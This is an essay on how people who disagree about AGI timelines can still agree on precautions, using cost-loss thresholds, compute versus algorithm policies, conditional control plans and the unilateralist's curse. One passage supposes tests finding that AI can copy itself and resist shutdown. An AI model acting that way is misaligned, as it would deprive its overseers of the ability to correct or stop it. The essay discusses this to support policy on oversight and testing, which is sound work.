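People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a decision. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability × loss prevented > cost.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if AGI arrived by the date Alice and Bob are forecasting for. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of that is above 5%, so Alice at 44% and Bob at 8.5% should both take it. If it would prevent a loss of only 5 units, the threshold is 20% and only Alice should take it. They should find out whether the threshold lies between their probabilities before spending another month on the forecast.

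One skeptic in the institute's project saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This argument is convincing for modest measures such as testing new systems before release. It is less convincing for something as drastic as halting AI development for decades, which a person might accept at 25% and refuse at 1%. The size of a safety budget can also reasonably depend on the probability, even if the decision to have one doesn't.

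Two people with identical forecasts can also want opposite policies. Suppose one expects AGI in a given year because a fitted compute model predicts it, and the other because they expect a necessary new idea by then. Only the first expects a ten-year freeze on physical compute to delay AGI. Somebody choosing between a limit on chips and a limit on publishing new algorithms therefore needs to know the reasons behind people's forecasts, which an average of their dates would hide.

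Alice and Bob can also agree on a plan that depends on future events. Bob might refuse to pay for strict controls now but agree to them if independent testers find that AI can copy itself and resist shutdown. He thinks he will probably never have to pay, and Alice thinks the controls will be in place when they're needed. Nearly all participants in the institute's project said this finding would make them more worried. A few concerned participants said it would reassure them slightly, because it would show that the tests work, but they could still support acting on the result. The plan fails if the danger comes before the tests detect it, so Alice should insist on testing early and often.

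Such bargains are much harder when one party can act alone. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). In this situation, called the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic company decides for everybody. Whether Bob needs Alice's consent then matters more than his objections to her model.
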